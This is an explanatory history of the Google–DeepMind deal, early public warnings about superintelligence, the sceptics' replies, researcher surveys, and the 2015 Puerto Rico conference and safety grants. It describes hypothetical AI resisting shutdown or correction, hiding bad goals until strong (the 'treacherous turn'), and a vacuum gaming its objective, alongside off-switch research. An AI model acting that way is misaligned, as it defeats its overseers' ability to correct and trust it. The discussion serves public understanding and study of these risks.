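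Musk and Nosek then tried to raise the money to stop the sale. Isaacson writes that at a party in Los Angeles they spent an hour in an upstairs closet on Skype, trying to win Hassabis over. Musk argued that Page was the wrong person to control the future of AI. If investors could influence DeepMind from inside, both men should have had some influence. Musk was a shareholder, and Nosek had championed the company at the firm that gave it its first large investment. But they seem to have had no power to block the deal, since they had to make a rival offer and plead with Hassabis to take it.

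Hassabis had good reasons to refuse Musk's offer. Musk was rich in 2013, but Google was far richer and already owned the computers DeepMind needed. Musk also lacked Thiel's backing, and it was doubtful that he could raise enough money without it. Accounts conflict on whether Musk or Google offered DeepMind more independence. Musk objected to Page in particular, but one very rich man would have controlled DeepMind whichever way Hassabis decided.

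### What Google paid and promised

Google confirmed the purchase on 26 January 2014 but wouldn't give the price. The technology site Re/code reported that day that the price was $400 million and that Page had led the deal himself, in a story excerpted by Payne (2014) in *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind*. Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, reported more than $500 million the same day. Hodson later gave $600 million, and Metz and colleagues $650 million. Some of the difference may come from payments that Hodson says depended on the founders staying, but nobody has published a breakdown.

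DeepMind had about 75 employees in December 2013, and its website was a single page, according to Slashdot's *Google Buys UK AI Startup Deep Mind*. Google therefore paid roughly $5 million to $9 million per employee. It had paid more, about $15 million each, for the three members of Hinton's group, but presumably not all of DeepMind's 75 employees were researchers. Re/code called the deal in large part a talent acquisition. DeepMind had no product to sell, so it's hard to see what else Google could have been buying.

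Tallinn's 1% of DeepMind would have been worth between $4 million and $6.5 million in the sale to Google. Even the lower figure is more than twice what the whole AI safety field spent in 2014. Musk also made a profit, but because Google bought every share, he lost whatever insight into DeepMind his investment had given him.

The founders set two conditions. Google couldn't use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent safety board of technologists and ethicists would oversee any AGI the company built. The evidence for the board is unusually good, because Efrati reported it on the day of the sale, citing two people familiar with the deal. Metz and colleagues reported the military ban almost ten years later, though they had spoken to Suleyman, who was there. DeepMind also kept its headquarters in London.

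Hodson reports that in the year before the sale, Google and DeepMind signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drafted by senior London barristers. It gave the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever the company might create it. A source who knew the transaction insisted to Hodson that this was much more than a cosmetic concession. Another source told him that all three DeepMind founders sat on the board. If so, the board was hardly independent of DeepMind, though it was independent of Google.

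The founders insisted on both conditions, and no account credits the investors with either. The LessWrong review describes Suleyman as the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for a board. The founders could insist because Google wanted them and their researchers, who could all have gone to work for Facebook, while shareholders had nothing comparable to withhold. Musk, Thiel or Tallinn may have encouraged the founders in private, but Legg was already thinking about the danger before any of them invested.

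Agreeing to the board was also a fairly small concession for Google. The contract covered a technology that didn't exist and that most computer scientists in 2014 would have said was decades away. Google could start using DeepMind's researchers and narrower systems immediately, and would learn what it had given up only if the researchers built AGI.

Musk did get a seat on the board. According to the Substack review, Hassabis invited him to avoid hard feelings about the sale. If that was the reason, Musk's fight against the deal helped him get the seat at least as much as the $5 million he had spent to keep watch on the company.

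## Who else was persuaded in 2014 and 2015, and who was not?

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, few famous people had said in public that AI might end humanity. By March 2015 Stephen Hawking, Musk, Bill Gates and Altman had all said so. Much of the public argument followed Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a July 2014 book that Musk, Gates and Altman each recommended. Several people who ran AI research at large companies thought the warnings were misguided.

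### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom had made parts of the argument in 2003, including the paperclip maker and the unrivalled first system. The book's main steps are roughly these:

1. Intelligence and goals are independent, so a system at more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
2. Almost any final goal gives a system reasons to keep running, protect its goal from changes, improve itself and gather resources, since all of these help it succeed. He calls this instrumental convergence.
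3. A superintelligence with a slightly wrong goal would therefore tend to resist correction and take resources that people need.
4. The jump from human-level ability to superintelligence might take days or even hours, which would leave almost no time to correct mistakes.
5. So people need to work out how to control such a system before anyone builds one.

Step 1 claims only that a brilliant paperclip maker could exist, so someone can accept it and still expect engineers to build something nicer. Bostrom replies that goals are hard to state. A machine told to make people smile could paralyse their faces into permanent grins. Testing might not catch the error, because a clever system with the wrong goal would predict that misbehaving would get it switched off, and would cooperate until it was too strong to stop. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn". If he is right, good behaviour in tests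 cannot show that a system is safe, which makes the idea hard to assess.

For step 4, Bostrom writes the speed of improvement as a fraction:

dI/dt = D ÷ R

Here I is the system's intelligence, D is the skilled effort going into improving it, and R, which he calls "recalcitrance", is how hard it is to improve. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, D grows in proportion to I, and the outcome depends on R. The table below starts I at 1 and sets the constant k so that I doubles every year when R stays fixed.

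| What happens to R as the system improves | Equation | Intelligence after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion (R ∝ 1/I) | dI/dt = kI² | Infinite on paper after about 17 months |
| Stays the same | dI/dt = kI | About 1,000 |
| Rises with the square (R ∝ I²) | dI/dt = k/I | About 3.9 |

Bostrom works through the first two cases. The third is the same gap as in Good's argument. Bostrom had reasons to expect R to be low near the human level, for example that a system might get much better just by running on more computers or reading the internet. But he was guessing about a machine nobody had seen, which makes the fast takeoff the least secure step. The argument also depends on it less than people often assume, because a system with the wrong goal that took ten years to mature would still be dangerous if it hid the problem throughout.

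### The warnings

The first famous warning came out before the book. On 1 May 2014 the British newspaper The Independent published *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, by Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. A version was already circulating by 22 April, when the blog post *We should take Skynet seriously* quoted it. The four used a new Johnny Depp film to introduce Good's argument. They wrote that an "explosive transition" was possible, and that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They added that if aliens announced that they would arrive in a few decades, people would presumably do more than promise to leave the lights on, but that people were doing little more than that about AI.

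Hawking and colleagues named four nonprofits as the exceptions, among them the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute. Moss (2014) notes that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the Cambridge centre's advisory board. Tallinn had co-founded that centre, and he and Tegmark were among the founders of the Future of Life Institute. Hawking had therefore joined the debate through the same small circle as Tallinn.

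Musk tweeted in early August that Bostrom's book was worth reading and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". A day later he hoped that people were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. At MIT in October he said, "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon," which *The Doomsday Warnings AI CEOs Gave When They First Founded Their Companies* quotes (Wright, 2026). He guessed that AI was humanity's biggest existential threat and said he was inclined to favour some regulatory oversight. At the same event he called settling other planets life insurance, though by his own account it wouldn't protect against AI.

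Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said in January 2015, while answering questions on Reddit, that he was worried about superintelligent AI. He expected that machines would first take over many jobs without being superintelligent, and that this would be good if people managed it well. A few decades later, he thought, they would be intelligent enough to be a concern. He said he agreed with Musk and didn't understand why some people weren't worried. That March, at a conference in China, he recommended Bostrom's book to Robin Li, the head of Baidu.

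Altman wrote the longest of these statements, in two blog posts in February and March 2015. The LessWrong page *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence* reproduces both. He had planned to write only about what to do, but readers of his drafts made it clear he first had to explain why anyone should be afraid. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone.

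Altman called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the subject, and his first post largely summarizes it. He wrote that a machine could wipe people out without hating them, just as we wash our hands without ill will towards the bacteria. He thought progress might look slow and then "go vertical", but allowed that it might also be too gradual to notice.

In a footnote, Altman suggested estimating the date by asking when a computer could simulate a brain's 100 trillion synapses, each carrying about five signals a second. That is 5 × 10¹⁴ signals a second. The fastest supercomputer in early 2015, China's Tianhe-2, could do about 3.4 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, nearly seventy times as many. If one signal took one operation, the hardware already existed and only the algorithms were missing. But in 2003 Bostrom had used a figure of 10¹⁷ operations a second for a brain, about three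 times what Tianhe-2 could do. Altman's method therefore couldn't show whether the hardware already existed or was still a few years away, and it didn't address when the algorithms would arrive.

Altman's second post went further than the other warnings by proposing a policy. He wanted governments to regulate the development of superhuman AI, in the United States through a new agency. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Beyond some threshold, developers might have to work on computers cut off from any network, get human approval for each round of self-improvement, and submit code to outside reviewers. He doubted that these safeguards would stop anything except accidents. Ideally, he wrote, regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". The same reasoning supports starting a well-intentioned AI lab, and by May Altman was emailing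 Musk about starting one.

He was blunter on stage that June. In a clip that Wright quotes, he said AI would "most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", but that people would create great companies in the meantime. The remark was partly a joke, and it also fairly described what he did next.

Hawking, Musk, Gates and Altman all expressed concern about AI within ten months, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because their views were not fully independent. Musk, Gates and Altman had all read Bostrom, Gates cited Musk, and Hawking wrote with Tegmark and Russell. Of everyone named so far, only Russell did AI research for a living. Someone who had already weighed Bostrom's argument had little reason to change their mind because Gates found it convincing. Their support did make the subject respectable, though, as Tallinn had hoped to do by lending his own name.

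### The people who were not persuaded

Rodney Brooks had directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In November 2014 he wrote that it was a mistake to worry that malevolent AI would appear in the next few hundred years. He thought the people who worried had mistaken real progress in one part of AI for progress towards a machine with intentions. He added that, with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years.

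Brooks was right about the AI systems of 2014, which were all narrow. But he argued against the risk of malevolent AI, which Bostrom had explicitly set aside. Bostrom's hypothetical paperclip-making AI would harm people as a side effect of pursuing its goal, without any hostility toward them.

Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, had an objection that does address Bostrom's argument. He argued in the years that followed that people seek power and fear death because evolution built those drives into them, and that machines won't have such drives unless engineers put them in, which they have no reason to do. Russell's answer is a short version of step 2 of Bostrom's argument. A robot told to fetch the coffee can't fetch it if it's switched off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.

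I find LeCun's rejoinder stronger than his opening.

In a public exchange with Russell in 2019, LeCun said that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that people would correct mistakes as they found them, as they do with other technologies. He and Russell therefore disagree more about whether engineers would notice a bad design in time than about what a badly designed machine would do. Whether engineers would notice in time depends on the speed of takeoff and on whether a system could hide its faults, the two parts of Bostrom's case that had the least evidence.

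LeCun also later told the *New York Times* that he, Zuckerberg and several Facebook colleagues tried, without success, to talk Musk out of his fears at a dinner in November 2014. In early 2016 Zuckerberg wrote that the danger seemed far-fetched, and much less likely than disasters from disease or violence. He gave no estimate for either, so this was a hunch, though the other side's probabilities were also little more than hunches.

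Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, told *Wired* in December 2014 that fears about AI were normal but misguided. He said the mechanical loom had put some people out of work but left nearly everyone better off. His example of the state of the art was a Google network that had learned to recognize cats from YouTube videos. The loom comparison is a good response to worries about jobs, but it has little to do with a machine that people can't switch off. Google had agreed to a safety board for that kind of machine less than a year earlier.

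LeCun, Zuckerberg and Schmidt worked for companies that stood to lose from regulation, and Brooks sold robots. But LeCun and Brooks also understood the existing systems far better than Musk or Gates did. The two sides also agreed more than the headlines suggested, as LeCun signed the January 2015 open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial.

### Two comparisons with Mars

Andrew Ng, then Baidu's chief scientist, made the best-known sceptical remark at a computing conference in California in March 2015. He said that killer robots might exist in the far future, but that he didn't work on preventing them for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He thought the subject distracted people from a nearer problem, the jobs that AI would eliminate.

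Russell replied in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

The two comparisons differ in how much warning people get. A Martian city of a million people growing at 2% a year would take about 350 years to reach a billion, so its residents could safely leave overpopulation to their descendants. A lack of air would kill the first crew on the day it landed. Ng's comparison is reasonable if AI takes decades to pass from human level to superintelligence and its faults are visible along the way, but Russell's is better if the step is quick or the faults are hidden.

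Russell's version also assumes that people are already preparing for the trip. This was more obviously true in 2019 than in 2015, when DeepMind was one of very few groups openly trying to build AGI. Russell had answered the claim that it was too early to worry with a different example, on Edge in November 2014. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933, and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. This shows how badly an expert can misjudge a breakthrough, but it is one case, and many promised breakthroughs never came.

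At least one of Ng's researchers was interested in the opposing view. Dario Amodei, who then worked at Baidu and later co-founded Anthropic, read drafts of Altman's posts, and Altman singled him out for thanks.

### What did AI researchers in general think?

In 2012 and 2013 Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller sent a questionnaire to 549 people, of whom 170, or 31%, replied. Their invitation, reprinted in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), told recipients that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book. They asked respondents when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

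Of the survey's 170 respondents, 115 had attended conferences on AGI or on the philosophy of AI, and another 26 belonged to the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, where only a tenth of those invited replied. The remaining 29 came from a list of the 100 most-cited AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives the same 50% date, 2040, for the most-cited researchers and the AGI conference-goers, which suggests that enthusiasts did not pull the dates forward.

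Respondents were much less sure about a fast takeoff. Their median estimate was a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI and a 75% chance within thirty years. They also gave about a one-in-three chance that the result would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. So Bostrom's own survey supported his claim that the subject was serious, but gave rather little support to a takeoff within days.

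Larger surveys followed. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, has run one four times since 2016, asking when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. The dates have moved a great deal:

| Who answered | When | What had to arrive | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 experts (Müller and Bostrom) | 2012–13 | Most professions, at a typical person's level | 2040 |
| 352 researchers (Grace) | 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 |
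| 738 researchers (Grace) | 2022 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2059 |
| 2,778 researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |

Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, noted that the date had moved by only two years in six. A year later it was more than a decade earlier, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT between the two surveys, which suggests that researchers were reacting to events as much as foreseeing them. The answers also depended on wording. When researchers were asked in the 2023 survey when machines could fully automate every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same question, the answer was 2116.

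The median respondent to that survey also put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, or 10% on one version of the question. Critics suspected that worried people were more likely to respond. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that she had ignored her invitation because she doesn't answer emails from strangers asking for work. AI Impacts' *FAQ* has a good reply to the critics, which is that the median was still 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines. Grace concedes there that the forecasts probably aren't very reliable.

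AI researchers appear far less alarmed in the largest survey of them. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. They asked respondents what one thing about AI worried them most, and did not ask for dates or probabilities, which they think hide how uncertain and divided scientists are. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%. About 87% thought the benefits of AI at least balanced the risks.

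The survey's response rate was low by either measure. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey, while AI Impacts reports 4%, counting the responses that reached the analysis, out of 99,516 invitations.

The two surveys are easier to reconcile than their organisers suggest, because a researcher can put a 5% chance on extinction and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. Existential risk was the main worry of a minority of researchers in 2024, but the belief that AGI is possible was no longer fringe. In the larger survey, 51% agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025).

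### Forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers April and May, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, AGI becomes more likely than not sometime between 2050 and 2065.

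That is later than Müller and Bostrom's 2040, but the standard is much higher. The system has to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. It would presumably match a typical person in most professions sooner.

One of the panel's short-range forecasts was nearly met while the survey was still open. The experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI system would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May 2026, the evaluator METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

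Opinion about what to do has also shifted. More than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

### Which claims about timing have failed?

Musk made the most specific prediction. In a comment that appeared on Edge in November 2014 and soon disappeared, he wrote that something seriously dangerous could happen within five years, "10 years at most". He said he knew this from his exposure to DeepMind, in which he had invested $5 million. No such event happened within five years or ten, so that exposure may have misled him about how quickly AI would become dangerous.

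Bostrom, by contrast, underestimated how quickly programs would improve at the board game Go. In *Superintelligence*, he noted their rapid progress and thought they might beat the world's best player in about a decade. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, in March 2016, less than two years after the book came out.

Human-level AI did not arrive by 2022, which was the likely outcome under a forecast that gave it a 10% chance. Altman's forecast of "probably still decades away" can't fail before 2035 at the earliest. Gates's forecast looks less accurate, because he expected machines to take over jobs a few decades before they became intelligent enough to worry about, and by 2026 the same companies were building both kinds at once.

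Neither Ng nor Brooks gave a date that can be checked soon, but both implied that serious work on the danger could wait for generations. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of that research.

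## What did the founders' money build in AI safety research?

In 2015 Tallinn, Musk and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz paid for a private conference in Puerto Rico and for grants to 37 research teams, most of them at universities. The grants totaled about four times what the field had spent the year before. They were still a small fraction of what Google had paid for DeepMind, but they gave computer science professors a respectable way to work on AI safety.

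### Two new nonprofits

In 2011 Tallinn shared a taxi in Copenhagen with the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price and told him that, in his gloomier moments, he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than of cancer or heart disease. Price was struck that someone so successful in software took the danger seriously. He brought in Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, who had written that civilisation had no better than even odds of surviving the century. In 2012 the three founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, reportedly with close to $200,000 from Tallinn. Its researchers study engineered diseases, climate change and nuclear war as well as AI.

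Tallinn founded the Future of Life Institute in the Boston area in March 2014 with Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who wrote with Hawking that spring, and three others. Nearly everyone worked unpaid. The institute spent $2.9 million in 2015, 89% of it on research grants, according to its *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016). Musk was by far the largest donor. Tallinn alone paid for the Puerto Rico conference, and a few smaller donors, including the writer Sam Harris, covered other early work.

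The Puerto Rico conference was cheap. The institute spent about $145,000 on conferences in 2015, or 5% of its total spending, and most of the conference money went to this one. Unless Tallinn had paid large bills the year before, the conference cost him roughly as much as one of the research grants that came out of it.

### The Puerto Rico conference

Seventy-nine people met in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists the eleven members of the organising committee, who included all three founders of DeepMind, the research directors Peter Norvig of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell, who had written the standard AI textbook with Norvig. Nobody on the committee came from MIRI or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had done most of the existing work. A sceptical researcher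 reading the invitation would have seen mostly leaders of the profession.

Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Vinge, all fringe figures, came anyway. They appear in the group photograph with Musk, Google's general counsel Kent Walker, and the machine learning pioneer Richard Sutton. Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the three best-known deep learning researchers, are not in it, but Hinton's former student Sutskever is.

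The organisers admitted no journalists, so that people would speak candidly, and nobody could share a talk without the speaker's permission. They also kept the meeting secret until it was over, according to the LessWrong post *Slides online from "The Future of AI"*. The privacy made sense for people who worked at large companies, because an engineer who told a reporter that AI might be dangerous could expect a headline about the Terminator.

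The programme led up gradually to its strangest topic, an intelligence explosion. Saturday was mostly about AI's effect on jobs. On Sunday morning Hassabis and Dileep George of Vicarious discussed how and when people might build human-level AI. Musk had invested in both their companies. The organisers asked everyone to wait until four o'clock to ask what a human-level AI would do, and the schedule left several free hours on the beach before then. The afternoon session, titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", had talks by Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman. Legg, Vinge and Yudkowsky sat on the panel.

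### A letter that almost anyone could sign

The conference led to an open letter, which the Future of Life Institute published that January and later posted as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signers recommended research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". About 8,600 people had signed by the end of the year, including Hinton, LeCun, Bengio, Hassabis, Norvig and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

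The words "risk", "safety", "superintelligence" and "extinction" do not appear in the letter. The closest thing to a warning is a phrase about avoiding "potential pitfalls". The drafters mostly praised the field's progress and said that AI might help to end disease and poverty. They also presented the concern as the profession's own, citing a panel on the long-term future of AI that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, had run in 2008 and 2009. They asked for more research and did not mention regulation or slowing down, so researchers probably had little reason to object.

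The twelve-page agenda that came with the letter was more specific. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, wrote the first draft. Daniel Dewey was then at the Future of Humanity Institute. They began with jobs, driverless cars, autonomous weapons and privacy, and then divided the technical work into four problems:

1. Verification, or proving that a system meets its specification ("Did I build the system right?").
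2. Validity, or making sure that the specification is what people want ("Did I build the right system?").
3. Security, or keeping attackers from manipulating the system.
4. Control, or being able to correct the system once it is running.

A proof about an AI system usually has the form "if the environment meets condition φ, the behaviour meets requirement ψ". Even if the proof is correct, the system can do harm if φ is false or ψ is the wrong requirement. A car that engineers have proved safe on dry roads might crash on ice. A robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible might repeatedly empty its container onto the floor and collect the same dirt. A better proof wouldn't prevent this, because the vacuum cleaner already meets its requirement.

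The long-term half of the agenda applies the same headings to machines that surpass people. Verification, for example, becomes much harder when a machine can rewrite itself. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that a sufficiently powerful formal system can't prove its own consistency, so a machine that relies on proofs has trouble showing that an equally capable successor will reason soundly. The shared headings probably did more to win over mainstream researchers than any argument about extinction, because someone who had spent a career verifying software could find that subject on page four and the superintelligent version of it two pages later.

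Russell, Dewey and Tegmark defended long-term AI safety research by comparing it to home insurance, which is worth buying even though the house probably won't burn down. They also cited the Astronomer Royal, who called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956, as an example of an expert wrongly dismissing a technology. The insurance comparison is a good reply to anyone who demands proof that AGI is coming, but it leaves out the chance that the research won't work. A household with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of losing a $300,000 house can sensibly pay about $300 a year for insurance because the insurer will definitely cover the loss. Research with a one-in-ten chance of preventing a disaster is worth only a tenth as much as research certain to prevent it.

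The letter's breadth also made the signatures weak evidence of what the signers believed. LeCun could sign it while thinking fears of a hostile superintelligence were silly. Musk drew a stronger conclusion in the announcement reproduced as Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." He said he agreed with them and was giving $10 million.

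### Musk's $10 million

Musk announced the gift on 15 January 2015, ten days after the conference. CSER, which Musk already advised, reported that most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to economics, law, ethics and policy (CSER, 2015). The institute planned to give away $6 million first. Nearly 300 teams applied for a total of $105 million.

Musk required the institute to spend the $6 million evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. One-year projects drew only on the first year's money, so funding them would leave the institute with money in later years that it couldn't assign. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains how the charity evaluator helped to stretch some projects over more years. The Open Philanthropy Project, which GiveWell ran with Moskovitz's foundation, added $1,186,000 of its own.

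The institute announced 37 grants on 1 July. It has described the total as $7.1 million and, on its present website, as $6.5 million. The individual grants in its 2015 annual report add up to $6.7 million. They include:

| Recipient | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | $1,500,000 | A centre for AI strategy and policy |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | $342,727 | Machines that learn what people value |
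| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | $250,000 | Aligning superintelligence with human interests |
| Manuela Veloso, Carnegie Mellon | $200,000 | AI systems that explain their decisions |
| Michael Wellman, Michigan | $200,000 | Dangers from automated trading |
| Heather Roff, Denver | $136,918 | Human control of autonomous weapons |
| Paul Christiano, Berkeley | $50,000 | Machines that act as an overseer would have wanted |
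| Katja Grace, MIRI | $49,310 | Forecasting AI progress |
| Kaj Sotala, Theiss Research | $20,000 | Teaching machines human concepts |

Bostrom's centre received more than a fifth of the money. Bostrom shared the grant with CSER, and the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) put its value at £1 million. The median grant for the 32 research projects was about $130,000.

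At least 13 of the 37 recipients had attended the Puerto Rico conference, and they received about half of the money. The conference had gathered most of the people who already cared about AI safety, so many of them were likely to win grants even without favouritism. The grants to the other recipients are better evidence that Musk's gift brought new people into the field.

Some of those people largely disagreed with Musk about the danger. Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI, attended the conference, signed the letter and won $200,000 to study how an AI system can notice that it is in a situation its designers never anticipated. He welcomed the programme but complained the same month that press coverage of it was spreading misconceptions (Etopia News, 2015).

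### What the grants produced

Grant recipients had published 43 peer-reviewed papers by the end of 2016, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017), and they published another 33 in 2017. Russell's group wrote one of the most influential. Earlier researchers had tried to make machines infer a person's goals from behaviour, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Taken literally, this method might lead a robot that watches someone make coffee to conclude that it should want coffee itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Russell's student Dylan Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues, treats the problem as a two-player game. The human and the robot are both scored by what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is. The robot therefore does best by watching and learning from the human, who does best by teaching it.

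A follow-up paper by the same group showed that uncertainty about the goal also gives the robot a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose a robot assigns a 60% chance to its plan being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance to its being worth −10. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting for an owner who knows which is true and will stop a bad plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot should leave the off switch alone. This is a good partial answer to Russell's worry that a robot would resist being switched off because it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. But the benefit shrinks as the robot becomes surer of itself or less confident in its owner's judgment. An owner who makes the wrong call with probability e reduces the value of waiting to 6 − 10e, so above a 40% error rate this robot would do better to ignore its owner.

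At Bostrom's institute, Stuart Armstrong worked with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind on a related problem. A robot that can sort boxes indoors or carry them in from outside may learn to stay inside if its owners often stop it outdoors when it rains, because the interruptions reduce its reward for outdoor work. Their paper *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) showed how to keep interruptions from biasing what a learning system comes to prefer. Some common learning methods already avoided this bias, and others needed a small change. The method depends on someone noticing the problem and still being able to interrupt the system.

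MIRI's researchers used part of their grant to work on logical induction, a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Their algorithm works like a betting market, with prices set so that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The researchers hoped it would help a machine reason about successor machines whose every step it couldn't check. The theory is elegant, but the algorithm is much too slow for practical use.

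Grace's project was far cheaper. Grace (2015) explained in *New funding for AI Impacts* that her $49,310, with a further $8,700 from Oxford, was enough for a part-time researcher until September 2016. In the summer of 2016, she and her colleagues ran the first of their surveys of AI researchers.

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* reports that Dewey, who had joined Open Philanthropy by then, thought four of the 37 projects were especially likely to help the field grow. Nine more seemed promising and probably wouldn't have happened otherwise. Eight had gone to people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with time and money, and these people would probably have done something similar anyway. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that some professors would describe their existing research as safety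 work without changing it. Small budgets may have encouraged this, since many three-year projects received only about $60,000 a year, less than one graduate student costs.

These judgments are hardly independent, since Dewey had helped to draft the research agenda and administer the grants before he assessed them. But they are more critical than such reports usually are, and for a field with almost no track record, it seems like a decent result that about a third of the projects were both promising and new.

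The choice of subjects was the bigger failure. GiveWell noticed in 2015 that deep learning was under-represented among the winners. The reviewers had advised finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between rounds, perhaps because the grants were too small to justify the paperwork. One grant of $121,642 went to a project on when deep networks make mistakes. Given what companies built over the following decade, the program should have funded several more like it.

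### From critic to funder

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, a former journalist, set up the foundation Good Ventures in 2011 and relied heavily on GiveWell for advice. In May 2012 GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky published a long post on LessWrong explaining why he wouldn't recommend the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. He agreed that preventing human extinction was a good cause. His main objections were roughly these:

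1. The Institute hoped to design a goal that a superintelligence could safely pursue. A single mistake in the design could be fatal, so building such a machine would be very dangerous even with a theory that looked sound.
2. People could build "tool AI" instead. Google Maps finds the best route and displays it, but doesn't drive the car.
3. The Institute's picture of the future needed many separate things to turn out in a particular way.

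He also thought that the Institute had few impressive supporters, little to show for its work, and too much confidence in its own rationality.

Yudkowsky replied the next month. He argued that Google Maps can be a harmless tool because everyone knows what makes a route good and can check the answer. A tool that planned how to cure a disease would have to pick one plan out of billions to show its user, so it would need some measure of a good outcome, and the user couldn't foresee everything the plan would do. The problem of specifying the right goal would therefore remain. This argument is convincing for very powerful planners but less so for modest ones, whose suggestions people can check. Karnofsky's proposal also has a commercial problem, because a company can usually make more money from a tool by letting it act. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's director, accepted much of the criticism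 of how it was run, and three years later he went to work for GiveWell.

Karnofsky explained his change of mind in a 2016 essay. He had assumed that AI experts had strong reasons not to worry but weren't bothering to explain them, and his best guess at those reasons had been the distinction between tools and agents. Then he got to know people in the field, saw how they received Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and heard reports from Puerto Rico, where his colleague Howie Lempel had been. He concluded that the experts had no such reasons. His inference is safer than Musk's because it doesn't require the researchers who signed the letter to share his fears, only that none of them had a decisive reply.

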